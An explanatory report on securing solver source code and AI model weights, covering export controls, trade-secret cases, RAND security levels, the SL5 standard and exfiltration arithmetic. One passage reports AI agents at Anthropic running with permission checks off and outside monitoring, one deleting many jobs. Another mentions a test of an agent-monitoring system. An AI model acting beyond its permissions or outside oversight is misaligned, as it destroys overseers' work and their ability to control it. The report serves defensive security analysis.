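A program's export class is a poor guide to whether a weapons designer would want it. Engineers can use LS-DYNA to model the compression inside a nuclear warhead, yet it is in the lowest class, EAR99, while HFSS, which simulates electromagnetic fields, has a control number. Restrictions on EAR99 software depend almost entirely on checks of the country, user and use. Ansys' terms forbid exporting its products for the development or production of missiles or of nuclear, chemical, biological or conventional weapons. They also forbid exports to Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba and parts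 of Ukraine.

The export rules for a restricted NASA code can depend on why it was developed and how it was released. A program that predicts the forces and heating on a vehicle re-entering the atmosphere probably belongs on the military list if NASA developed it for a military vehicle. Otherwise, it may fall under the dual-use list's entries for software used to develop rockets, and a licence to export it to China would be hard to get. If NASA released the program only to American users, the recipient can't pass it on, whatever its export class.

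Suppose a professor in Georgia asks a colleague in Ohio for a copy. The destination is the United States, the user is a well-known American and the use is research, so the request passes every check. If the professor is really someone like Song Wu, all three answers are wrong. The procedure works only if the sender knows who is asking, and a sender who doesn't may make an illegal export without knowing it. The government can impose civil penalties under the EAR without proving intent, though criminal charges require such proof.

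### Foreign colleagues and cloud AI services

The EAR treat releasing controlled source code or technology to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A company in Vermont that shows controlled source code to a Chinese engineer in its office has exported it to China under the EAR. The rule doesn't cover US citizens or permanent residents. It also excludes executables, so letting the same engineer run the program is not a deemed export.

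A deemed export of EAR99 source code seldom needs a licence. ITAR is much stricter, and an owner with one ITAR module in a large repository should keep that module separate so that foreign engineers can work on the rest.

Whether sending source code to a cloud AI service counts as an export depends on where the server is and who reads the code. If an engineer in Ohio sends controlled code to a server in Virginia and only the model processes it, that shouldn't be an export, because the code has stayed in the country and no foreign person has seen it. If the server is in Dublin, the engineer has sent source code abroad, and BIS has long treated that as an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The EAR exempt some transfers that stay encrypted from end to end, but a model needs readable text,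 so an owner would need legal advice before relying on that exemption for an AI session.

The provider's staff are a less obvious risk. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access isn't a release, so merely employing foreign engineers shouldn't matter. It would matter if one of them opened a flagged session and read a controlled routine. An owner of controlled code therefore needs to know the nationality of anyone at the provider who may open its sessions, as well as where the servers are.

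Export controls can also apply to a model's answers. According to Just Security, leading models can probably generate technical information that ITAR or the EAR control. If a company gives its coding agent access to a controlled solver and a foreign employee asks how a routine works, the answer may disclose information the company couldn't lawfully have shown that employee directly.

### What the controls do about theft

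Export law affects theft only indirectly, because someone who breaks into a network to steal a solver won't apply for an export licence. It limits how many people and places lawfully hold a copy, and it requires owners to find out who their customers are. It can also create business for thieves. When an American company had to refuse a Syrian customer, the customer turned to Xiang Li.

The case of Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, is a good test of how well export controls restrain the companies that own the software. In February 2015 the Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) on the Entity List, saying NUDT had used American components in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's export control officer told staff about the listing the same day, according to the Department of Justice's *Cadence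 Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*.

Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university, using the cover name Central South CAD Center for it. That May, the subsidiary's head of sales told colleagues to use that name in English and to write NUDT only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive". Employees installed equipment on NUDT's campus, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's portals. Some of the people who hid the customer's identity from compliance staff also earned commission on sales.

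Cadence ended its relationship with Central South in September 2020, after at least 59 exports. It then agreed to transfer the contracts to Phytium, a chip company closely linked to the university, and continued to supply Phytium until February 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cadence Design Systems to Pay $95 Million Penalty to BIS* (2025) values the exports to Central South at $45.3 million.

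In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, subject to a judge's approval, and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties, about three times the value of the goods. A penalty this large gives other owners a strong reason to check their customers, but it came almost ten years after the first illegal sale, and NUDT had used the tools for more than five of those years. Cadence's defences against intruders would not have helped, because the downloads were authorised.

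The Entity List also has a gap in its coverage of affiliates. The Bureau of Industry and Security extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed organisations in September 2025 but suspended the change that November, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. The affiliates rule wouldn't have made much difference to Central South, which was already covered because it was NUDT under a different name.

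Chinese research on hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, is a harder test. According to Asia Times, The Washington Post in 2022 counted 300 sales since 2019 of advanced software from nearly 50 American companies to Chinese groups involved in missile programmes. The sales often went through private Chinese distributors. Asia Times also describes a Chinese paper from 2020 in which researchers used Ansys software to simulate the airflow around a hypersonic missile.

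Ansys lists nearly all its products as EAR99, although Asia Times calls the software "classified". A civilian buyer in China can usually get an EAR99 product without a licence. The restrictions apply to the missile work and to any listed buyer. A distributor that claims to be buying for a car maker can evade both restrictions, and Ansys might learn the truth only from a published paper, if at all. A Commerce Department official told the Post that companies "cannot self-blind", meaning they must not avoid learning who their customers are. But it is much harder to prove what a company should have noticed than what Cadence's staff wrote in their e-mails.

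The paper doesn't establish how the researchers got their copy, which could have been licensed, resold or cracked. Asia Times suggests, without offering evidence, that China may also have examined the source code of American tools to make its own versions.

### The short life of control number 4E091

For most of 2025 and 2026, model weights had an export control number that nobody enforced. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of certain advanced closed models under a new number, 4E091. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that the threshold is 10²⁶ training operations and that the rule excludes open-weight models and any closed models weaker than the open-weight ones. DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about a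 thirtieth of the threshold.

Companies didn't have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025. That month the under secretary of commerce, Jeffrey Kessler, told Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officials not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, although many people thought Kessler's instruction had ended the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this also removed 4E091.

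Weights no longer have their own control number. Unpublished weights presumably fall into EAR99, so a developer still can't send them to an embargoed country or a listed organisation without a licence. Published weights are outside the EAR, like other published software.

The repeal probably made little direct difference to theft. The control would have bound developers and their employees. Rozenshtein argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that a control on weights mainly affects staff who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents. Such a control could shut out researchers needed to fix a dangerous model. It would also keep some potential insider thieves away from the weights, but nationality is a crude way to identify them, and American employees can steal too.

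One provision of the AI Diffusion Rule addressed theft more directly. It gave organisations and countries easier access to American models and chips if they accepted certain security measures. A developer with weights in a foreign data centre would have had a legal as well as a commercial reason to demand good protection there. That incentive disappeared along with the rest of the rule.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted two AI models that had no export control number. It told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security can send such an "is informed" letter to a single company without first publishing a rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that treating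 a model as a controlled item is novel, and so is treating access to it as an export.

Harvard Law Review doubts that the second part was lawful. A customer of a hosted model never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so it is hard to say that the developer has released them. The government could reply that customers can use distillation to extract a model's abilities from its answers. But the EAR exclude executables from deemed exports even though an expert can, with a lot of work, recover source code from them. By the same logic, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every answer an export of the model.

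That comparison may weaken as AI makes executables easier to read, since the exclusion makes most sense while recovering source code from them is slow and incomplete. According to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026), the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. That ended the immediate dispute but didn't settle the legal question. In January, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

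### Renting chips to run stolen weights

Khawam argues that once weights are stolen, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Computing power is the obvious one, because stolen weights are useless without it. Until November 2026, however, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced American chips could rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network wasn't subject to the Export Administration Regulations.

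The November rule closes part of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in any country if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point. Those that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

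BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

The limit for "significant" computing is a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which comes to roughly 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of these chips. A thief with a stolen model of a trillion weights needs far fewer for most purposes:

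| Task | H200 chips | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model for a small team, at two bytes per weight | 16 | 2% |
| Retrain all of its weights | 120 | 16% |
| Reach the limit | about 760 | 100% |

Training on another trillion tokens would take almost five months with 120 chips and about 23 days with 760. The rule therefore allows plenty of computing power for an intelligence agency to run a stolen model or a company to fine-tune one, but it is a real obstacle to someone who wants to develop the model's successors or offer it to millions of customers. A small tenant might still be affected if the data centre's other Chinese customers took the total over the limit.

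The licence duty again falls on those who export the chips or run the data centre, and it depends on what they know. NUDT used a cover name for more than five years with help from its supplier's sales staff, and a company renting computing power for a stolen model could try the same. State thieves may also have domestic chips, or American ones they bought before the restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around the limits on chip sales, and the rule will probably do more to prevent that than to prevent theft.

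### China and the European Union

China has begun to consider similar protections for its own AI developers. *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026), citing Reuters, reported in July 2026 that officials had met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss limiting access to the country's best models. The officials were also considering national security charges for people who steal or leak Chinese AI technology. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) adds that Beijing was weighing export restrictions that could cover open-weight models.

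These were reports of discussions, and Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November. If China adopts such charges, an engineer who moves from a Chinese developer to a foreign one could face a much more serious accusation than breach of contract. Foreign companies would then need to be as careful about what new Chinese employees bring with them as American companies are about departing employees.

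Uren was also certain that the United States would add some Chinese technology companies to the Entity List to protect American models. Listing a company accused of distillation would make it harder for the company to obtain American chips and software, but would not retrieve the answers it had already collected.

The European Union controls dual-use software under Regulation 2021/821. The exporter checks a common list, numbered much like the American one, and applies to its national authority for a licence. Unlisted software can still need a licence if the authority tells the exporter that the software may be for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The regulation exempts most software already in the public domain.

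EU rules differ from American ones in two ways that matter to a European solver developer. The EU has no general deemed-export rule, so letting a Chinese engineer read listed source code in Munich isn't in itself an export to China. But sending listed source code electronically to a server outside the EU is an export, and so is making it available to someone outside the EU. A team in Munich that uses an AI service hosted in Virginia could therefore be exporting its code every day. A general authorisation covers most listed items going to the United States and several other close partners, if the exporter registers and follows its conditions. A European company with American source code must also follow the American rules.

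### Suing the thief

A trade-secret owner can sue for damages and a court order, or report the theft to prosecutors, who can seek a prison sentence. Both routes require proof that the information was secret and valuable and that the owner took reasonable steps to protect it. In a civil case under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used the secret by improper means.

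A trade-secret case is easiest to make against the person who copied the files. It is much harder to make against that person's new employer, which often has more money and can do more damage with the secret. xAI sued OpenAI over eight xAI employees who had left to join OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case on 24 February 2026 because the complaint described what the employees had done before they joined OpenAI but not what OpenAI had done, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. She gave xAI until 17 March to file a new version.

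An earlier success had weakened xAI's case. The company had obtained a court order that kept Xuechen Li, one of the former employees, from working at OpenAI until he no longer had xAI's files. OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. Since Li never started there, xAI couldn't plausibly argue that OpenAI had benefited from his work. Owners should know that such an order can weaken a later claim for damages, though most would accept this because keeping the secret is worth more.

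Judge Lin applied the law of California, where many AI developers are based. Some American states let a trade-secret owner argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. California rejects this argument because it would in effect stop people from changing employers.

### Proving that stolen code shaped a product

Owners of ordinary software can look for signs of copying in a rival's product. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, a case about engineering design software, a federal judge let the trade-secret claims proceed because the rival's products allegedly had "identical idiosyncrasies and bugs" that only large-scale copying could explain. Shared bugs could also expose a copied solver.

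The self-driving car company WeRide used a competitor's rapid progress as evidence of trade-secret theft. WeRide's former chief executive had founded the competitor, AllRide, which publicly demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another former employee's last day at WeRide. An expert testified that nobody could have developed those abilities independently in that time. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual position on the roof that WeRide's source code was written for. In 2019 the court found this evidence sufficient for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant before trial.

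Coding agents will make fast development less convincing as evidence of theft. If one engineer with Claude can translate half a million lines in 11 days, a competitor can more plausibly say that it built a new product in ten weeks without stealing anything. WeRide's argument should remain useful for work that AI can't speed up, such as years of crash tests. A new solver that matched unpublished test results on its first release would be suspicious however quickly its developers could code.

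Theft of an AI training method is harder to prove than theft of model weights. An owner who obtains a copy of stolen weights can compare them with the originals, but a stolen method leaves no such evidence. It may have improved the rival's model, but so may many other changes, and developers can't fully explain how any of them produced a particular ability. Beck Reed Riden suggests that owners check the rival's patents, papers and product features for details that match the stolen files. Such matches could persuade a judge to let a case continue, and the owner could then demand the rival's internal records.

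Those records are the best evidence in such a case and the evidence a guilty defendant has most reason to destroy. The owner should therefore send the defendant a demand to preserve them no later than the day it files suit. A Chinese weapons laboratory would ignore the demand, and an American court has no practical way to search the laboratory's computers.

Prosecutors can avoid part of this problem because stealing a trade secret is a crime whether or not anyone uses it. The jury could convict Linwei Ding of theft without evidence that Google's files had contributed to any Chinese supercomputer. But prosecutors must prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and to prove economic espionage they must also connect the theft to a foreign government. They failed to prove that connection in Ding's case, and he received a sentence of a year less a day.

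### Charging suspects who stay abroad

American prosecutors charged eight people abroad in the engineering software cases. Only two have appeared in an American court: Nima Golestaneh, whom Turkey extradited, and Xiang Li, whom investigators lured to Saipan.

Even so, a charge makes travel dangerous for years, which may matter a lot to an engineer who wants to attend conferences or work abroad. It can also warn other targets. The charges against Song made public the kinds of organisation he approached and the method he used, which might otherwise have stayed in an investigator's file. A researcher who had received a similar request could then look through old e-mails.

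If prosecutors keep a charge sealed, the suspect may travel and be arrested, but other companies don't learn about the method used. The charges against the two Iranians became public almost five years after the break-in at Arrow Tech, too late to help any company the same people had attacked in the meantime.

Criminal charges warn other owners, which lets them find thefts they have missed, but they also reveal what investigators know. A suspect who never appears in court never gets to challenge the evidence, and news reports may treat the accusation as fact, as some did with Song. China could also respond by charging American engineers, especially if it adopts the national security measures it is reportedly considering. These are good reasons to charge only when the evidence would stand up at trial, but they don't outweigh the benefit of the warning.

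Prosecutors have more influence when the beneficiary of a theft is a company that does business abroad than when it is a laboratory that designs missiles for its own government and has no foreign customers to lose. Sinovel's two managers and its recruit never stood trial in the United States, but the company did. It had turbines in Massachusetts and a reputation to protect with foreign customers, and it agreed to pay restitution.

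## Choosing and testing security measures

Courts can punish a thief and sometimes make whoever benefited pay, but they can't make stolen files secret again. An owner therefore has to prevent the copying, or slow it down enough to notice and stop it. A solver team and an AI developer do this work in the same order, though the best measures for each differ.

1. List what must not leave. For a solver, this includes the source code, defect database, test results and material data, and the keys that sign releases and licences. For an AI developer, it includes the training methods and every copy of the weights, even those saved partway through training. Note where each copy is, including backups and copies held by suppliers.
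2. Name the strongest attacker the measures should stop. Ask who would want each file and what they could spend to get it, and write down which attackers the organisation has decided not to defend against.
3. Cut the number of people and machines with access. An engineer who works on tyres can use a compiled version of the explosives routines without seeing their source code. A researcher can query a model through an interface that never hands over the weights.
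4. Require two people to approve any bulk copy. The second must understand the request well enough to refuse it. Change the pairs from time to time, because people who always work together can more easily agree to steal.
5. Limit outgoing data. Block every connection except those to named destinations, and cap the volume on the rest.
6. Watch for misuse. Compare unusual copying with what other departments know, such as who has just resigned.
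7. Rehearse a theft. Put a harmless file of the right size beside the real ones and have a trusted team try to get it out. Time how long it takes anyone to notice, and then how long it takes to stop the transfer.

Two incidents at Anthropic show why both times matter. A security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says that contractors at outside data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them access to an unreleased model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, so most of the delay was in detection. In the other incident, AI agents ran with their permission checks off and outside Anthropic's monitoring. Staff noticed only because one of the agents deleted a large number of jobs. A thief can copy files without deleting anything, so a rehearsal should also avoid causing obvious disruption.

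### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each grade of attacker. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Regular updates, a second proof of identity at login, access only for those who need it, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights only on servers, a record of every copy, hardware login keys, tests by outside experts |
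| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, decoys |
| SL4 | Standard state operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, isolated storage, integrity tests for staff, practice thefts |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, software and hardware only from the most reliable sources |

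SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this was the best next step, although it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024.

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, two layers let through 9% of attempts, four let through 0.8%, and eight let through about one in 15,000. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator can switch off all eight, an attacker can get past them all by bribing that person.

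SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company could meet SL2 and still lose its source code to an engineer like the one Sinovel recruited. SL3 is therefore the lowest sensible target for a valuable solver or a leading model. RAND designed the levels for model weights, but most of the measures up to SL3 protect other files too.

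The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and disagreed more at each higher level. Some insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others called that limit unnecessary or unworkable.

RAND's security levels date from 2024, and attackers can now do more for the same money. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a secured test network for $168, and a model that can do this gives an amateur some of the skills RAND expected only of professionals. An owner should have current AI models attack its network, under human supervision, before assuming that SL2 still stops the attackers it was meant to stop.

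### The SL5 standard

RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve Security Level 5 (SL5). The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that current best practice still falls short of it. The task force brings together AI developers, data-centre operators and government specialists. In March 2026 it published a first draft of a standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

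In this design, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", isolated groups of machines inside a larger network that has no outside connection. The enclaves run only code that staff have tested and cryptographically signed, so nobody can develop code there interactively. Researchers and AI agents run their experiments on the larger network instead. Hardware caps the data flowing out of each enclave, and anything over the cap has to leave on encrypted disks.

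The standard's requirements for the building borrow from the rules for rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secrets. They include double-door entrances, a ban on wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Computers give off faint radio signals that a spy could read, so the racks that hold the weights need 100 decibels of shielding, which cuts a signal's power to a ten-billionth. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

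AI chips need their own defences in case an intruder takes over the computer they are plugged into. They must block that computer from reading their memory, encrypt the traffic between chips and resist tampering. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for some of these protections, and that makers of such chips don't promise protection against physical attack.

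The draft starts with buildings, hardware and staff vetting because they take longest. A company can change a login rule in an afternoon, but it can't add a security feature to a chip after the design has gone to the factory, and shielding a data centre already full of servers would be slow and expensive. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. To do that, they have to order suitable chips and buildings years before they know whether they will need them.

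The rule that each enclave must stay in one building could constrain developers the most. Developers increasingly want to train one model across several sites, which have to keep exchanging updates. If an update is 2 terabytes and the cap is 50 gigabytes a day, each exchange takes 40 days. Couriers with encrypted disks could manage perhaps one exchange a day, but ordinary training needs many thousands. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites may be impossible under this rule, and ask for ideas.

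They also leave the size of the cap open and doubt whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The company's own security chief would certify that its buildings meet the standard, which is weak evidence for an outsider.

### What the AI companies say about themselves

In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard it calls ASL-3, with more than 100 controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company still does not aim to stop sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack, and it adds that no leading developer can stop them. Its stated aim is therefore near SL3, but with less protection against insiders.

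Anthropic lists ten measures for protecting weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people and hourly identity checks for the most powerful cloud accounts. It removed caveats on six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell how well any one measure works. Anthropic also expects theft to become more attractive as it closes easier routes to its models' abilities, such as distillation.

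Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends a level for each dangerous capability, without stating the level the company has reached:

| What the model can do | Recommended level |
|---|---|
| Greatly help with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction or large-scale manipulation | SL2+ (SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded criminals) |
| Substantially speed up AI research | SL3 |
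| Do the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | SL4 |

Google DeepMind accepts that states may want a model that is good at hacking, but still recommends only SL2+, arguing that defenders could use AI too and that stronger security would slow innovation. This recommendation was easier to justify before models could take over a secured network without help. A thief could use a stolen model on the first day, while defenders might need months to fix the weaknesses it can exploit.

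The framework also allows weaker security if it matches how other companies protect similar models. The least careful company could then set the standard for the rest. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, supports SL2+ but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

OpenAI is the hardest of the three to place because its safety policy ties protection to a model's capabilities but uses its own thresholds instead of RAND's levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the evaluation group METR, found commitments on weight security in 11 companies' policies, but a commitment is weak evidence of how well a company carries it out. OpenAI's security chief and several people from Anthropic contributed to the SL5 standard, but their contributions do not commit either company to following it.

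The best outside estimate is informal. In *Security*, a talk in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) judged that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were much further behind. She co-leads the SL5 task force and talks to the companies' security staff, so she is well informed but also has a reason to stress the gap. Her estimate is now 18 months old, and at least one developer has since tightened its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and that fewer people and programs have permanent access to systems that contain weights.

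A test is better evidence. Early in 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. But the test covered agent monitoring, and no outsider has published a comparable test of any company's defenses against weight theft.

### How long a copy takes

Weights have one natural defence, their size. Two terabytes are 16,000 gigabits, so a connection that carries one gigabit a second needs 16,000 seconds to move them. A cap changes the picture completely for weights and hardly at all for source code:

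| | 2 terabytes of weights | 2 gigabytes of source code |
|---|---|---|
| At 1 gigabit a second | 4.4 hours | 16 seconds |
| Under a cap of 50 gigabytes a day | 40 days | 58 minutes |

Copying out the source code takes 58 minutes only if the hardware spreads the 50 gigabytes evenly over the day. If the cap is only a daily total, copying still takes 16 seconds and uses 4% of the allowance.

The extra days give the owner time to notice. If the security team has a 10% chance of spotting the transfer on any given day, it would catch a 40-day transfer more than 98% of the time, but a 4.4-hour one only about 2% of the time. With a 1% daily chance, it would catch only about a third of 40-day transfers. A chance that low is plausible, since the intruders at F5 reportedly stayed for well over a year, so a cap without good monitoring may only delay the loss.

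Thieves can also compress the weights to a quarter of their size, which cuts the transfer to ten days. But they can't use the whole allowance without crowding out normal traffic. If staff already send 30 of the 50 gigabytes, a full copy takes 100 days, or more than three and a half years if the thief adds only 5% to normal traffic to avoid notice.

Outgoing data is much harder to cap for a public service. At about four bytes per token, a service that produces a trillion tokens a day sends out 4 terabytes of text, enough to hide two copies of the weights. This helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about caps, with some calling them extremely useful and others calling them ineffective and harmful to normal work. Caps suit unreleased models and research machines, which send out little data. For a public service, the owner can put the cap between the weights and the machines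 that serve customers, and check that only ordinary text passes through.

In May 2025, Anthropic described its own caps on outbound data as preliminary and hoped to lower them until an attacker would struggle to finish a theft before anyone noticed. To set the caps, its staff had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also made unusual traffic easier to recognise.

These measures don't stop someone who can plug in a disk. A fast portable drive can copy 2 terabytes in about half an hour, so the machines that hold weights also need locked rooms and disabled ports.

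### What protects source code instead

To make stealing 2 gigabytes of source code take 40 days, an owner would have to cap outgoing data at 50 megabytes a day, about as much as a few e-mails with photographs. But much of the 2 gigabytes is old versions and test files, and a thief could still take a million lines of current code in a day, since that is only about 40 megabytes. An engineering company couldn't operate under a cap low enough to help.

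For source code, where the data goes and how people read it matter more than the volume. Engineers can work on a remote machine that sends only a picture of the screen to their laptops, so the files never reach a computer they can take home. They can still photograph the screen, but at 50 lines a picture, a million lines would take 20,000 pictures. A thief who wants one clever routine needs only a few pictures, so the owner should also split up the repository and let most engineers read only the parts they work on.

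An alarm should go off when the access log shows someone copying a whole repository or starting to read parts unrelated to their job. Coding agents make suspicious access harder to spot because they open many files very quickly. If each agent has its own account, security staff can use the log to distinguish an agent looking for a bug from an engineer collecting files before a move to a competitor.

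An owner can also add a decoy routine that no part of the solver uses, give it an attractive name, and investigate anyone who opens it. If the routine later turns up in a competitor's program, that is good evidence of copying.

AI training methods need the same treatment, because they are also too small for their size to hinder theft. The only real way to limit the risk is to limit how many people know them.

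### The measures against the known thefts

The best way to check a list of measures is to ask what each would have done in a real theft. RAND describes two further cases. In Operation Aurora, which became public in 2010, intruders used targeted phishing to steal trade secrets from Google and other American companies. In 2022, a group called Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft, which described the group's access as limited.

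| Theft | Most likely to have stopped it | Little or no help |
|---|---|---|
| Song Wu (charged) | A call to the supposed colleague on a known number | Intruder detection, caps |
| PRODAS (one guilty plea, two men charged) | Matching every download to a customer and a hardware key | Staff vetting |
| F5 | Taking the exposed system off the internet | Staff vetting |
| Sinovel | Two-person approval for bulk downloads | Defences against outsiders, caps |
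| Xiang Li | Running key functions only on the vendor's servers | Source-code security |
| Tianjin (unverified) | Alerts on large, steady transfers | The clients' own defences |
| Operation Aurora | Keeping secrets off machines that open e-mail | Staff vetting |
| Lapsus$ and Microsoft | Limiting what any one account can read | Caps |
| Meta and Mistral leaks | Hosting the model instead of handing out copies | The developers' internal defences |
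| Linwei Ding | Blocking uploads to personal accounts | Caps, defences against outsiders |
| Alleged distillation | Checks on customers and their usage | All protection of the weights |
| Cadence's forbidden sales | Customer checks by staff who earn no commission | All defences against intruders |

A measure that seems, in hindsight, to have been the right one may only have changed the thief's method. If Sinovel's recruit had needed approval for a bulk download, he might have copied a few files a day for months instead. The table is more useful for ruling measures out than for choosing them. Staff vetting doesn't secure an exposed server, and protecting the weights doesn't stop a customer from collecting the model's answers.

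Caps on outgoing data would clearly have helped in only one case, Tianjin, and nobody has verified that one. None of these thieves is known to have taken weights from inside a developer's network, which is the theft caps are meant to prevent. The case for caps therefore rests on arithmetic and expert opinion. The measures with the best record are cheap and ordinary, such as checking who is making a request, limiting each account and requiring a second person to approve large copies. Owners should adopt these before spending money on shielded racks.

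### After a theft

An owner who discovers a theft usually doesn't know how much the thief took or whether the thief is still in the system. The owner should first save the logs, which may be deleted automatically after a few weeks, and find every way in before closing any of them, because an intruder who loses one of three accounts will hide the other two more carefully.

1. Change the keys. Replace passwords, access tokens and the keys that sign releases, all at once if possible. If a thief may have the signing key, customers must stop trusting anything signed with it.
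2. Check the builds for tampering. Rebuild the current release on a clean machine from a copy of the source code made before the break-in, and compare the result with what customers received. F5 had two outside firms look for such changes, which is more convincing than the owner's word.
3. Fix the known flaws. Assume the thief has the defect database, and start with the faults that would let someone into a customer's network.
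4. Rerun the key simulations on a clean machine that has never been on the network. Compare the results with archived ones and with problems that have known answers. Include extreme cases, because the pressed aluminium block would have passed on a computer infected with fast16, which acted only at densities no ordinary simulation reaches.
5. Notify the people at risk. Customers need to know which versions to replace and which results to recheck. Tell investigators early as well, since they may know of other victims, but agree on a date for telling customers. F5's waited 67 days. If the code was export-controlled, ask a lawyer whether the licensing authority must know too.

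After a theft, owners can look for stolen copies and try to reduce the harm, though these steps can't switch the copies off. A solver's owner can check competing products for the solver's unusual faults, which may be a sign of copying. An AI developer can look for its model on hosting services and warn people it could harm. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can give defenders the same model so they can find the flaws before attackers do.

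The duty to report stolen weights is still unsettled. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, counts their theft as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposal dropped this condition, so any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights would count. The broader definition is better because a warning issued after a stolen model has hurt someone comes too late.

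### The cost in speed

Anthropic has given an unusually concrete account of what better security costs. From April 2026 it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off training and paused most new features. By early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. If the engineers spent three months on the effort, their time adds up to about 37 person-years, or nearly $19 million at $500,000 per engineer per year. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford this, though the delayed features may have cost more.

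The permanent drawbacks are harder to accept. A researcher who can't try out code next to the weights loses a little time on every experiment. Thiergart thinks that dividing up information as strictly as intelligence agencies do would be far too expensive for AI developers, that government clearances take too long, and that too many of the key staff aren't US citizens. RAND's experts argued most about the measures that would hurt productivity and collaboration.

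A rough calculation shows how much delay is worth accepting for better security. Suppose a developer is four months, or about 17 weeks, ahead of its rivals, and a theft would wipe out that lead. Measures that slow its research by 10% lose about five weeks a year, so they are worthwhile only if they cut the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 30 percentage points, which would be difficult. Measures that slow research by 2% need to cut it by only 6 points.

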